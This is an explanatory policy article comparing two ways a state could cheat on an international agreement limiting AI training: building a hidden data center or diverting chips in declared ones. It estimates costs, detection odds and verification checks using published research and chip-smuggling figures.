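# Diverting Declared Data Centers or Building Hidden Ones: How a State Might Cheat on an AI Training Agreement

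## What are the two ways to cheat on an agreement that limits AI training?

An AI training agreement would be a treaty or similar pact in which states promise to limit the training of AI models, for instance by allowing no model that takes more than a fixed amount of computation to train. No such agreement is in force, but researchers in AI policy and arms control have worked out in some detail what one might contain and how its members could check on each other. The verifier, which does the checking, may be a rival state or an international body. Checking matters because a state that holds back while its rival secretly continues falls behind. It may also gain little safety, since the rival's systems can still do the damage the agreement was meant to prevent.

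A state that signs the agreement and then cheats needs a great many AI chips. It can put them in a hidden data center, one it has not reported to the verifier, or it can use the chips in its declared data centers for work that the agreement forbids. The verifier already knows each declared data center's location, chips and permitted use. A government would choose between the two based on what each would cost and how likely the verifier is to notice.

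### What an agreement would limit

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider rules that would cap the computation in any one training run, require a license for each run, or ban certain training data or algorithms. An agreement might also cap the size of a data center or the speed of its internal network. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, add other rules, such as regular tests of powerful models for dangerous abilities and a halt to work on any model whose risks look unmanageable. They point out that most of the checking is the same for all these rules, because the verifier has to find out which models, data and code a state really used. Prohibited training is training that breaks whatever rule the parties have chosen.

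The easiest rule to picture is the cap on computation, which is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. According to Wasil and colleagues, training the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick for other AI chips, can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but chips fall well short of their peak in a real training run. If they reach 40 percent of it, 10,000 H100s deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and need about 29 days to get to 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips of any make that together match the computing power of 10,000 H100s are counted as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

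The same calculation also works in reverse. Anyone who knows how many chips a state owns, and how fast they are, can work out an upper limit on the training it could have done in a given month, so a verifier would want to count chips as well as FLOP. The other ingredients of AI are much harder to count. Baker and colleagues note that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up hardly any physical space. Chips are specialized, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that the supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so they would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings.

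Baker and colleagues set the threshold for a violation worth worrying about at the amount of computing that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Below that, a verifier would have to pry into ordinary computers, and small violations could not be distinguished from measurement error. Baker and colleagues also say the threshold could be far higher, since frontier developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

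FLOP is a crude measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart say the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and they use it partly because it makes the problem of verification easy to explain. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model took fewer than some number of operations does not show that the limit was set at the right level. They also doubt that any fixed cap could hold indefinitely, since algorithms improve and a given amount of computation produces a more capable model each year.

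In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a different measure for limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower score means a better model. A limit on perplexity would probably follow a model's abilities more closely than a limit on FLOP. Verifiers would still need to track chips, though, because they can only test the models they know about. Baker and colleagues likewise point out that even a perfect set of tests is useless against a hidden model.

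### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no state has accepted a binding limit on AI training. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions by AI, but neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The United States sees no need for global controls, while China is not opposed to oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact", but none of the four guardrails listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a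 line in the sand* (2026) is a cap on training. OpenAI's Pachocki wants developers to stop at common capability limits until they can better understand and monitor their models, and Anthropic wants the pace of frontier development tied to safety measures, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026). Fauchet's *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026) supports such limits but leaves open what they would be and who would monitor them.

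### Why a permitted data center is also a possible training site

People use AI chips mainly for training and inference. In training, a program feeds a model enormous amounts of text or other data, compares the model's predictions with what came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next prediction a little better. It repeats this until the budget or the data runs out. In inference, a user sends the finished model a question, and the chips compute an answer without changing the weights.

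Training an AI model and running one both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which AI chips are built to do. The same chip can therefore answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, largely by switching software. An agreement could avoid this problem by banning large AI data centers, but that would also end every service that runs in them. Any milder agreement would leave states with large numbers of chips that they may lawfully use to run models but could also use to train them.

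Training and inference differ in how much data the chips must exchange. When thousands of chips train a single model together, they constantly send each other gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, which creates very heavy traffic. For inference, a modest group of chips can hold a whole model and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent training. A group of 128 chips, say, would have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else, sufficient for text but far too slow for gradients. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. But someone has to install the limit and monitor it, and until then a state permitted to run inference on its chips can also use them for training. Scher and Thiergart also caution that a future agreement may have to cover inference itself, or post-training, the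 further training that a model gets after its main run.

### The two routes, and two variations on them

To compare the two routes, suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and requires members to report every site with more than a thousand high-end chips. One member has reported ten data centers, all for inference only, with a total of 500,000 H100-equivalents. Its leaders decide to train a forbidden model. As before, assume the chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed.

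In the first scenario, the state builds an eleventh site with 50,000 H100-equivalents and does not report it. This is a hidden data center, also called covert or clandestine in the literature. Once running, it passes the cap in about two months. The state has to keep everything about it secret, including the building, power supply, chips and staff. The chips need not all be in one building. Scher and Thiergart expect cheaters to try distributed training, in which several places with perhaps 5,000 chips each train one model over long-distance links. Because of this possibility, Baker and colleagues count scattered chips under one owner as a single cluster.

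Alternatively, the state leaves its chips where they are and uses a tenth of them, again 50,000, to train the forbidden model while the rest keep serving customers. The run takes the same two months. This is called diversion, a term from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors watch for reported uranium or plutonium going into weapons. The verifier already knows about the building, the power lines and the chips, but not what some of the chips are computing.

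A state can combine the two methods by moving chips from a declared data center to a hidden one. With 20,000 chips, it would need nearly five months to exceed the cap. It avoids having to buy chips in secret, but it still needs a secret building and power supply, and it must explain the missing chips at the declared site. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips in declared data centers and install cameras, mainly to make sure that the chips stay there.

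Finally, the state could break the agreement openly, expelling the inspectors and using all 500,000 chips to train the forbidden model. If all ten sites could work as one machine, which is a generous assumption, they would pass the cap in about six days. The verifier would know at once, but it is unclear whether other governments could respond effectively within a week. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that other governments could presume the worst, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

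These times are too short for secret training because they assume, wrongly, that hidden or diverted chips would work as well as chips used openly. The concealment penalty is the time, money and computing power that a cheater loses to secrecy. It differs considerably between building a hidden data center and secretly using a declared one.

### What the verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

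- Reports are accurate. If a state reports that it trained a certain model on certain data, it really did so.
- Reported work is compliant. An honest report can still describe a violation, as when a state openly reports putting a model into use and hopes nobody notices that the model lacked a required approval.
- Known data centers have no unreported uses.
- No hidden data centers exist, whether as separate sites or as unreported groups of chips inside a known building.

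If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place. Every large use of chips is either reported or unreported, and an unreported use must have happened either on chips the verifier knows about or on chips it does not. The evidence for the claims will never be conclusive, however, and Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent confidence as a level that a verifier might accept.

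Each way of cheating breaks one of the two claims about unreported activity. Diversion breaks the claim that known data centers have no unreported uses, and building a hidden data center breaks the claim that there are no hidden ones. Some cases don't fit this division neatly. A state that diverts chips might report the forbidden training as ordinary inference, which would make its reports inaccurate. A verifier could check for this with recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the reported work on trusted machines. To check for unreported work, it would need compute accounting, which tests whether the reports explain all the computation the chips could have done. An unreported cluster inside a declared building falls somewhere between the two routes, since it contains undeclared chips at a known site. Wasil and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, between unauthorized data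 centers and unauthorized training runs, but their unauthorized data centers include known sites that are larger than the rules allow.

A state could also split its cheating, doing half the forbidden computation at a hidden site and half at declared ones, so that neither half looks large. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues propose that each separate check be sensitive enough to detect violations half the size of those the agreement is meant to catch.

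They draw a further conclusion, which has large consequences for where a verifier spends its money. A cheater needs to get past only one of the checks and will choose the weakest. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the smallest of the separate chances:

P(caught) ≈ min(P(caught | false or non-compliant report), P(caught | unreported use), P(caught | hidden data center))

If a verifier would catch 90 percent of diversions of declared data centers but only 30 percent of hidden data centers, a careful cheater builds a hidden one and has a 30 percent chance of being caught. Catching 99 percent of diversions instead of 90 would not change that chance.

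Baker and colleagues note that this rule holds for a cheater who cares only about not getting caught. One who also cares about expense and delay may accept a greater risk of discovery to use a cheaper or faster route. For example, if a hidden data center would take three years to build, a state might choose diversion despite the greater risk because it could start next week on chips that were already running.

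## What does a state lose by building a hidden data center?

A state that builds a hidden data center must do in secret the work that technology companies do openly, with press releases, building permits and public power contracts. Every stage of the work adds to the concealment penalty and gives the verifier another chance to notice. The penalty depends on the size of the site, and this section uses the earlier example of 50,000 H100-equivalents and a two-month training run.

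### Chips that nobody has counted

The state first needs 50,000 chips that the verifier does not know about. Getting them secretly is hard because several parties keep records. The factory records how many chips it made, the seller records who bought them, customs officers may have logged the shipment, and under an agreement every declared data center would list its chips. The hidden chips have to be missing from all of these records, or the discrepancies between the records have to go unnoticed.

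The narrow supply chain for advanced chips helps the verifier. A single maker produces about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so a registry could begin with a handful of firms. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in July 2026, relies on the same fact. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains how they would track chips. Both governments send auditors into the chip factories, which may ship only to licensed customers, and existing chips move into licensed data centers that the other side can inspect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature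 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also relies on chip tracking and inspections, though it would halt the most advanced development altogether.

A registry makes chip removal risky even if inspectors look at very few chips. Suppose a state has declared 500,000 chips and moved 50,000 of them to a hidden site. An inspector picks entries from the registry at random and asks to see each chip. Every pick has a one in ten chance of landing on a missing chip, so the chance of finding at least one in *n* picks is

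P(found) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is about 96 percent after 30 picks. If the state had taken only 5,000 chips, the inspector would need about 300 picks to reach 95 percent. The arithmetic assumes that inspectors choose the chips themselves and can tell a real one from a dummy.

Chips might also report their own location. A chip would reply to a message by signing it with a built-in private key, and the reply time would give a maximum distance between the chip and the sender. Inspectors would learn only the chip's rough location and would not have to enter the building. But the method depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

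None of this does much about chips that left the factory before the registry existed. Many such chips would already exist when an agreement began, and the records for them are poor.

### What smuggling shows about the records

Since 2022 the United States has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips and has by default refused licenses for China, as *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) explains. That report is by C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. The export rules are the closest thing to a trial of tracking chips after they are sold, and the tracking has worked poorly.

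The most careful estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research organization Epoch AI, puts the total computing power smuggled to China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence. The median is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 3 percent of the world's. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the bottom of the range is close to what is already on record. The median would fill thirteen sites of 50,000 H100-equivalents each.

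When Bloomberg reported plans for Chinese data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, American officials thought that only about 25,000 such chips were in China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Sources doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. The low end of Epoch's range is more than eleven times the officials' figure, though some of the gap may come from later smuggling, and Epoch's range is in H100-equivalents rather than chips.

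In Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a C4ADS report from September, the gaps in the records are easier to see up close. Kondi followed three paths by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without credentials.
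- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, has a tangle of owners who may have ties to China.

The first item works out to about $30,000 a chip. At that price the 50 shipments held perhaps 450 chips, and the two tallies together come to about 500, less than a thousandth of Epoch's median. Kondi expects the tallies to be far too low, since they cover a short period and include only chips that a document mentions by name. Megaspeed's imports were much larger. If all $4.6 billion had gone to chips at $30,000 each, it would have bought about 150,000, enough for three hidden sites. Possible ties to China do not prove that any of the hardware went there, but a verifier would want to know where each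 chip is now, and sales records don't show that.

Other recent cases point to the same weakness. A Chinese university with close links to the military bought Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026 while on an American blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Reporters found the purchase because the university left it in its procurement records. Even buyers with licenses can be hard to trace. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes approved buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses. A registry built from existing customer records would include such entries, and inspectors would have to visit the chips to correct them.

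Hiding a working data center under an agreement would be harder than smuggling chips is now. China has no duty to enforce American export rules, and many smuggled chips presumably run in ordinary commercial data centers. Under an agreement, China would have promised to report them, and inspectors could check. Smuggling does show that a state may enter the agreement with several hundred thousand chips that its rivals can't account for. For such a state, getting 50,000 chips is probably the easiest part of building a hidden data center. A state that has to collect them after the registry starts is much worse off.

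Smuggled chips are also worth less than legal ones. According to RCR Wireless, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it does not service or repair restricted chips, that a modern data center needs a lot of engineering support, and that building one from smuggled products makes no economic sense. Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling, but the lack of support is real. It would hurt a hidden site more than most because the staff could not openly ask for help.

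### Seventy megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the server, the network and the cooling roughly doubles that, to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so the hidden site needs

50,000 chips × 1.4 kW = 70,000 kW = 70 MW

That is about as much electricity as 58,000 average American homes use. Nearly all of it turns into heat, which the operators have to remove day and night. If they did this entirely by evaporating water, they would need about 30 liters a second, or 2,500 tonnes a day. They could use air or a river instead, but air cooling would require large banks of fans, and river cooling would leave a patch of warm water. Putting the chips underground would hide the building, but the operators would still have to remove the heat.

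Power and heat therefore limit how large a hidden site can be. Alexander points out that most of the world's AI chips sit in data centers the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as whole power plants produce and are hard to hide. Epoch AI's public survey of the largest sites lists Amazon's New Carlisle data center in Indiana as the biggest by power, with 1,037 MW for its computing equipment. The hidden site needs only about a fifteenth of that, which is as much as many factories use.

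The limit is also getting looser. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and draws 946 MW, according to the same survey. That is about 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling, so 50,000 H100-equivalents on similar hardware would need about 43 MW plus cooling. Each new generation of chips will probably shrink the site further. A state that can get only old or smuggled chips misses most of this gain and has to hide a larger building.

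The state also loses time on construction. In 2024 xAI said it had set up 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days, but it worked openly, in an existing factory building, with suppliers eager to help. Large data centers more often take a year or two. Nobody has published a measured construction time for a secret one, but it probably wouldn't be faster, since the state can't advertise for contractors or order electrical transformers in its own name, and may have to spread out purchases to avoid attention.

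A hidden data center does no forbidden training until it is finished. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 50,000 H100-equivalents perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so the state forgoes about six training runs at the 10²⁶ cap for each year of construction. If construction takes two years, the two-month run ends 26 months after the decision to cheat. The same 50,000 chips inside declared data centers would already be running on the day of the decision. A state could shorten the wait by starting construction before it signs the agreement, as the AI Futures Project assumes China would.

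At $30,000 each, 50,000 chips cost $1.5 billion, and the state must also pay for the building, the power supply and extra secrecy measures. A government that wants a forbidden model badly enough can afford this. The delay is likely to hurt more, because the models it hopes to overtake will keep improving during construction unless the agreement prevents that.

### What outsiders can see from above

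Satellite imagery works well for monitoring a data center once its location is known. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* includes a September 2025 image of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, from which the analysts judged that two of the buildings were probably in full operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses similar methods to track the growth of the biggest sites.

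Finding a site that nobody has mentioned is harder than studying a known one. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the survey's analysts discover sites through news reports, satellite images and their own earlier research. They then study the images alongside any permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate the power and number of chips. A hidden data center would produce no news, public permits or company disclosures, so analysts would have only satellite images. In those, a 70 MW site could look like any other building with heavy cooling.

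If the survey's 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 percent of the world's stock, the world had about 22 million at the end of 2025. The two largest data centers by computing power, Colossus 2 and Abilene, have about 2.1 million between them. More than 90 percent of the world's AI computing power is therefore in smaller data centers, which people have had less reason to photograph, and that share is larger in late 2026 because the stock has grown. Four of the survey's five largest sites by power are in the United States and the fifth is in Malaysia. China has none of them, although by Epoch's smuggling figures it has roughly two million H100-equivalents.

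National electricity statistics would not reveal a site of this size. China uses roughly 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, and the hidden site would use about 0.6 billion, or one part in 16,000. A verifier would have to look at individual substations and power lines. The agreement would have to provide access to grid records, and the state being checked would still keep those records itself.

Baker and colleagues seem right to treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger checks. A survey could be more useful if it started from the state's list of declared data centers. Inspectors could then skip the buildings on the list and ask about every other large building with unexplained power and cooling.

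### Builders, staff and what they leave behind

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could catch a violation. Two of them, taps on network cables and sensors such as power meters, need equipment near the chips, so they can't help at a site the verifier has not found. Security features inside the chips help only if hidden chips still have to communicate with someone outside the site. The other three depend on people: programs that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Baker and colleagues note that these three are the quickest to set up because they need no new technology.

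How well they would work is anyone's guess. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear, and say that whistleblower programs depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A simple calculation shows how much turns on loyalty. Suppose 1,000 people know enough to expose the site, the secret has to last three years, and each person independently has a small chance *p* per year of talking. Then

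P(exposed) = 1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of exposure is about 95 percent. If *p* is one in ten thousand, it is about 26 percent. Nobody has measured *p* for such a project. The state would choose its workers carefully and watch them closely, and most of them might never learn what the building is for, which would make exposure less likely. But a single defector is enough to expose the project, and the number of people who know about it tends to grow with its size and age.

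A rival state can spy without anyone's permission, but Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find the results hard to check. An intelligence agency may be sure that a hidden site exists and still fail to persuade other governments.

A physical site largely solves that problem. Once it has been found, inspectors can return to it and satellites can photograph it again. The state can switch off the chips in a second, but it can't quickly remove a substation, cooling for 70 MW and the cables for 50,000 chips. If the chips are still there, inspectors may be able to trace their supplier by looking up the serial numbers in the registry. The state would also struggle to call the site a mistake, since the agreement required it to report the building and it failed to do so for years. If it had done the prohibited work in a declared data center, it could more easily dispute what the chips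 were computing.

### How much could a state hide?

The most detailed attempt to combine these penalties is "Covert AI Projects", a supplement to *AI 2040*. In the scenario, American analysts trace as many existing chips as they can when the deal begins. They find large data centers by their size and power use, and trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. The supplement considers how many chips a determined Chinese effort could have hidden before the deal.

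The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The forecasters assume that China starts a year ahead and that both countries act competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. Some discussion of the supplement has cited a median of 1.5 million. In the storyline, the hidden project has about 500,000. Alexander uses a rounder figure in his summary, writing that the two sides could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is just above the top of the supplement's range.

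Even the low end of these figures would take four sites the size of the 50,000 in the worked case, and the median of 1.5 million would take thirty. A single site for the median would need nearly 1,300 MW at the efficiency of Colossus 2, more than any data center in Epoch's survey. Chips will be more efficient by 2029 and so need less power, but the state would still have to hide either one very large site or a great many small ones. The median does not include the chance that someone finds the project after it starts.

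Alexander reports that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of still better ones until one side has a decisive advantage. The reason is that the project has so little computing power for research. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a follow-up post by one of the forecasters, gives the key number: with ten times less computing power for research, an intelligence explosion goes about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for larger gaps, a project with *R* times less computing power would go

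6^(log₁₀ R)

times slower. In the scenario about half of the world's chips, or 100 million H100-equivalents, work on AI research. A hidden project with 1.5 million has 67 times less, so it would go about 26 times slower, and something that took the open world six months would take it 13 years. The interval on Larsen's number turns 26 into anything from 10 to 44, and stretching an estimate for a factor of ten to a factor of 67 adds more doubt.

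Several assumptions behind the decade could fail. *AI 2040* makes all AI research public, so a hidden project could use the world's algorithms. To try to limit this advantage, it has the open world advance mainly by adding chips, which do not leak as ideas do. It also predicts that better lie detectors and monitoring will expose any hidden project by 2040, but those tools do not exist yet. A hidden project could also be harder than assumed, because some critics doubt that its chips would last. If heavily used AI chips wear out after about five years, a project that needs a decade would have to replace them all at least once, when a chip registry would already be in place.

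Larsen writes that the team remains substantially uncertain about the estimate, and that many of its members had different intuitions about hidden projects during the writing. He thinks further work could improve the analysis a good deal. The first question he lists is whether governments or companies could do something soon that would make hidden projects much less viable.

The decade is how long a hidden project needs to reach runaway progress. Breaking a cap on training takes far less time. If 1.5 million H100-equivalents could work as one machine at 40 percent of peak speed, they would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. Hiding 1 percent of the world's chips might therefore be tolerable if the agreement exists to prevent an intelligence explosion, but not if it forbids any model above the cap, because the state could finish the first forbidden model soon after it finished the site.

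## What does a state lose by running prohibited training in declared data centers?

A state that diverts chips in its declared data centers to prohibited training avoids nearly all the expense and difficulty of a hidden site. It already has the chips, power and cooling, and the chip maker will repair the hardware. The building needs no explanation, because its operator sells computing from it every day.

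Diversion still carries a concealment penalty. The state takes computing power away from paying customers, may have to train on a network better suited to inference than to training, and depends on commercial staff who never agreed to keep a state secret. The size of the penalty depends mostly on how many chips the state diverts.

### Five percent of a million chips

Suppose a state has declared 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. China's known holdings are about that size: Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use estimates by Epoch AI that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. The state diverts 5 percent, or 50,000, the same number as at the hidden site. If the chips reach 35 percent of their peak speed, slightly less than the 40 percent assumed so far, together they deliver

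1,000,000 × 0.05 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 1.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

and pass the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 66 days. If the state keeps going for two years, it gets about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eleven times the cap.

For some models, 35 percent is far too high. The AI company Reflection AI pretrained its Beam model (pretraining is the long main run in which a model learns to predict text) on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the chips averaged 18 percent of their peak speed while the run was executing, and only 77 percent of the elapsed time went into work that the final model kept. The rest went to crashes, restarts and other jobs. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 14 percent of peak. Beam uses only a small part of its weights for each word, and such models are usually hard to run close to peak, so 14 percent may be near the bottom of the range.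 But a cheater has no reason to expect fewer interruptions than Reflection AI, which was working openly.

| Share diverted | Chips | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% of peak | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP at 14% of peak | FLOP in two years at 35% | FLOP in two years at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 331 | 827 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 5% | 50,000 | 66 | 165 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 10% | 100,000 | 33 | 83 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 8.8 × 10²⁶ |
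| 20% | 200,000 | 17 | 41 | 4.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

Even at Beam's efficiency, a 5 percent diversion exceeds the cap in less than six months, but a 1 percent diversion doesn't exceed it in two years.

The level of the cap matters as much as the share. At 35 percent of peak, 50,000 chips need about 660 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but less than a week to reach 10²⁵, so a verifier enforcing the lower cap would have very little time to detect the training run.

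### How much slack a fleet has

If 50,000 chips were idle, the state could use them without turning away any customers. No fleet is fully busy. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which an AI company leaves 7 percent of its computing power idle, uses 64 percent for research that makes models more capable, and uses 19 percent to serve customers. The paper proposes that AI companies publish such figures and let outside auditors check them. Dean and Larsen, who are forecasters, chose the numbers as an illustration, so the 7 percent is only as reliable as their sense of how AI companies run.

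Seven percent of a million chips is 70,000, which is more than the diversion needs. But Dean and Larsen count three things as idle: spare chips ready to replace failed ones, chips that are down, and new racks that have not started work. Broken chips can't train anything, and using the spares leaves none to replace chips that fail, which happens often. Reflection AI's engineers had to restart the pretraining run 103 times in 22 days, losing about an hour each time, and several power failures knocked out their entire fleet. If half of the idle chips are usable, the state has 35,000 without taking any from other work and needs about 94 days to pass the cap.

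An agreement that bans training could itself create much more slack. In the example, most of the fleet works on research, and a state that stopped that research would have to find other work for those chips. The blog version of the same proposal includes a second example, in which the company cuts capabilities research from 64 percent of its computing power to 19 percent. Customer use takes up most of the difference, rising from 19 percent to 51 percent, and idle chips stay at 7 percent. It is hard to say whether customer use would really grow that fast. In a fleet of a million chips, the cut frees about 450,000. If the company found new work for nine tenths of them, the remaining 45,000 would almost cover the diversion. So the verifier should probably worry most in the months just after an agreement starts, when many chips have just been freed from research and nobody yet knows how much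 idleness is normal.

### What displaced customers cost

Once spare capacity runs out, the state has to take chips away from paying work. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, cited the company's stock market filing, which showed $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in spending on computing in the second quarter of 2026, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing. The ratio probably understates what a chip earns by serving customers, since part of the $5.6 billion presumably paid for research.

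Suppose an hour on an H100 costs $2. A 66-day run on 50,000 chips uses 79 million chip-hours, which cost about $160 million and would have brought in about $330 million in revenue. The chips alone for a hidden site cost $1.5 billion. Diverting the same 50,000 chips for two years uses 876 million chip-hours and loses about $3.6 billion in revenue. Diversion is therefore a cheap way to train one forbidden model but a fairly expensive way to run a permanent secret program, though a government could afford either.

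Turning customers away also attracts notice. Anthropic calls the market for computing "intensely competitive", so customers who can't get chips will complain or go to a rival. A cloud company that turns business away while a twentieth of its chips have no paying user will have to explain why to its own accountants, well before any inspector arrives.

### Networks built for answering questions

A data center with plenty of chips can still be a poor place to train. Traffic between servers is the main constraint on the speed of a large training run (*The Life of a Token*, 2026), and a network built for inference may carry far too little of it. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a machine built from second-hand chips costing $60 each that ran a 70-billion-weight model, but rules out using it for training. Training would need faster links between the chips and weeks of continuous running, during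 which the failure of one chip can wipe out a good deal of work.

Scher and Thiergart, whose proposal to cap the speed of connections between groups of 128 chips came up earlier, worked out how large the gap is. They used Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, with 405 billion weights:

- *Training.* After each step, every group has to send out one correction for each weight and receive the average of everyone else's. At two bytes per weight that is about 810 GB in each direction. A step took 6.2 seconds, so the group needs about 131 GB per second.
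- *Inference.* The same 128 chips can read about 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At 17 bits per token that is 85 KB per second.

Training needs about 1.5 million times more bandwidth than inference. Newer training methods exchange much less data, and to be cautious, Scher and Thiergart assume that these methods could cut the traffic ten-thousandfold. The cheater would still need about 13 MB per second, some 150 times what inference needs. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 125 KB per second. But loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so operators would need a fast connection from time to time, perhaps every 48 hours, and someone would have to monitor how they used it.

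A poor network would slow the cheater's training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that if exchanging corrections took 60 seconds per step instead of almost no time, training would take about ten times as long, so the 66-day run would take nearly two years.

How much the network slows prohibited training depends on which network the state already has. Companies built many of today's largest data centers for training, and an agreement does not by itself slow their networks. If a state declares such a site as an inference center, the network does not slow training there until the verifier requires a limit on it and checks that the limit stays in place. The network does slow training at sites built cheaply for inference and at sites where the limit is already installed.

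### Many sites and many employees

A state would spread a million chips across several sites, say ten declared sites with 100,000 chips each. It could divert half the chips at one site, which would keep the run on a single fast network but leave that site with only half its chips for normal business. Or it could divert 5,000 chips from each site, which would take only 5% of each site's chips but force the run to use long, slow links between cities. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reviews published tests of training over slow links, but the experiments it describes used four servers with eight chips each, more than a thousand times fewer chips than the state would divert. That evidence is aging, and the newer paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) starts from the concern that recent advances could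 allow frontier-scale training on scattered hardware.

People will know about the run at either kind of site, but the state has less control over who they are at a declared commercial data center. At a hidden site, the state picks the workers and posts guards. A commercial data center employs network engineers, schedulers, salespeople, accountants and support staff who were hired to run a business. Even if nobody tells them about the run, some will notice heavily used chips that no customer is using. They change jobs, sometimes to foreign companies, and because the site is declared, the verifier can ask to interview them.

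The formula for the hidden site's staff works here too, with person-years in the exponent. Suppose 300 people know enough to expose the diversion, and each has a yearly chance *p* of talking. A 66-day run takes up 54 person-years, so

P(exposed during the run) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁴

which is about 5 percent if *p* is one in a thousand and 42 percent if it is one in a hundred. The first figure is much lower than the 95 percent for a hidden site with 1,000 insiders over three years at the same *p*, simply because the run ends so soon. But commercial employees are probably more likely to talk than handpicked ones, so the second figure may be closer to the truth. They also go on knowing after the run is over. If the secret has to last through the following year as well, the chance of exposure is 30 percent for the lower value of *p* and 97 percent for the higher. All of these numbers rest on guesses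 about *p* and about how many employees would understand what they saw.

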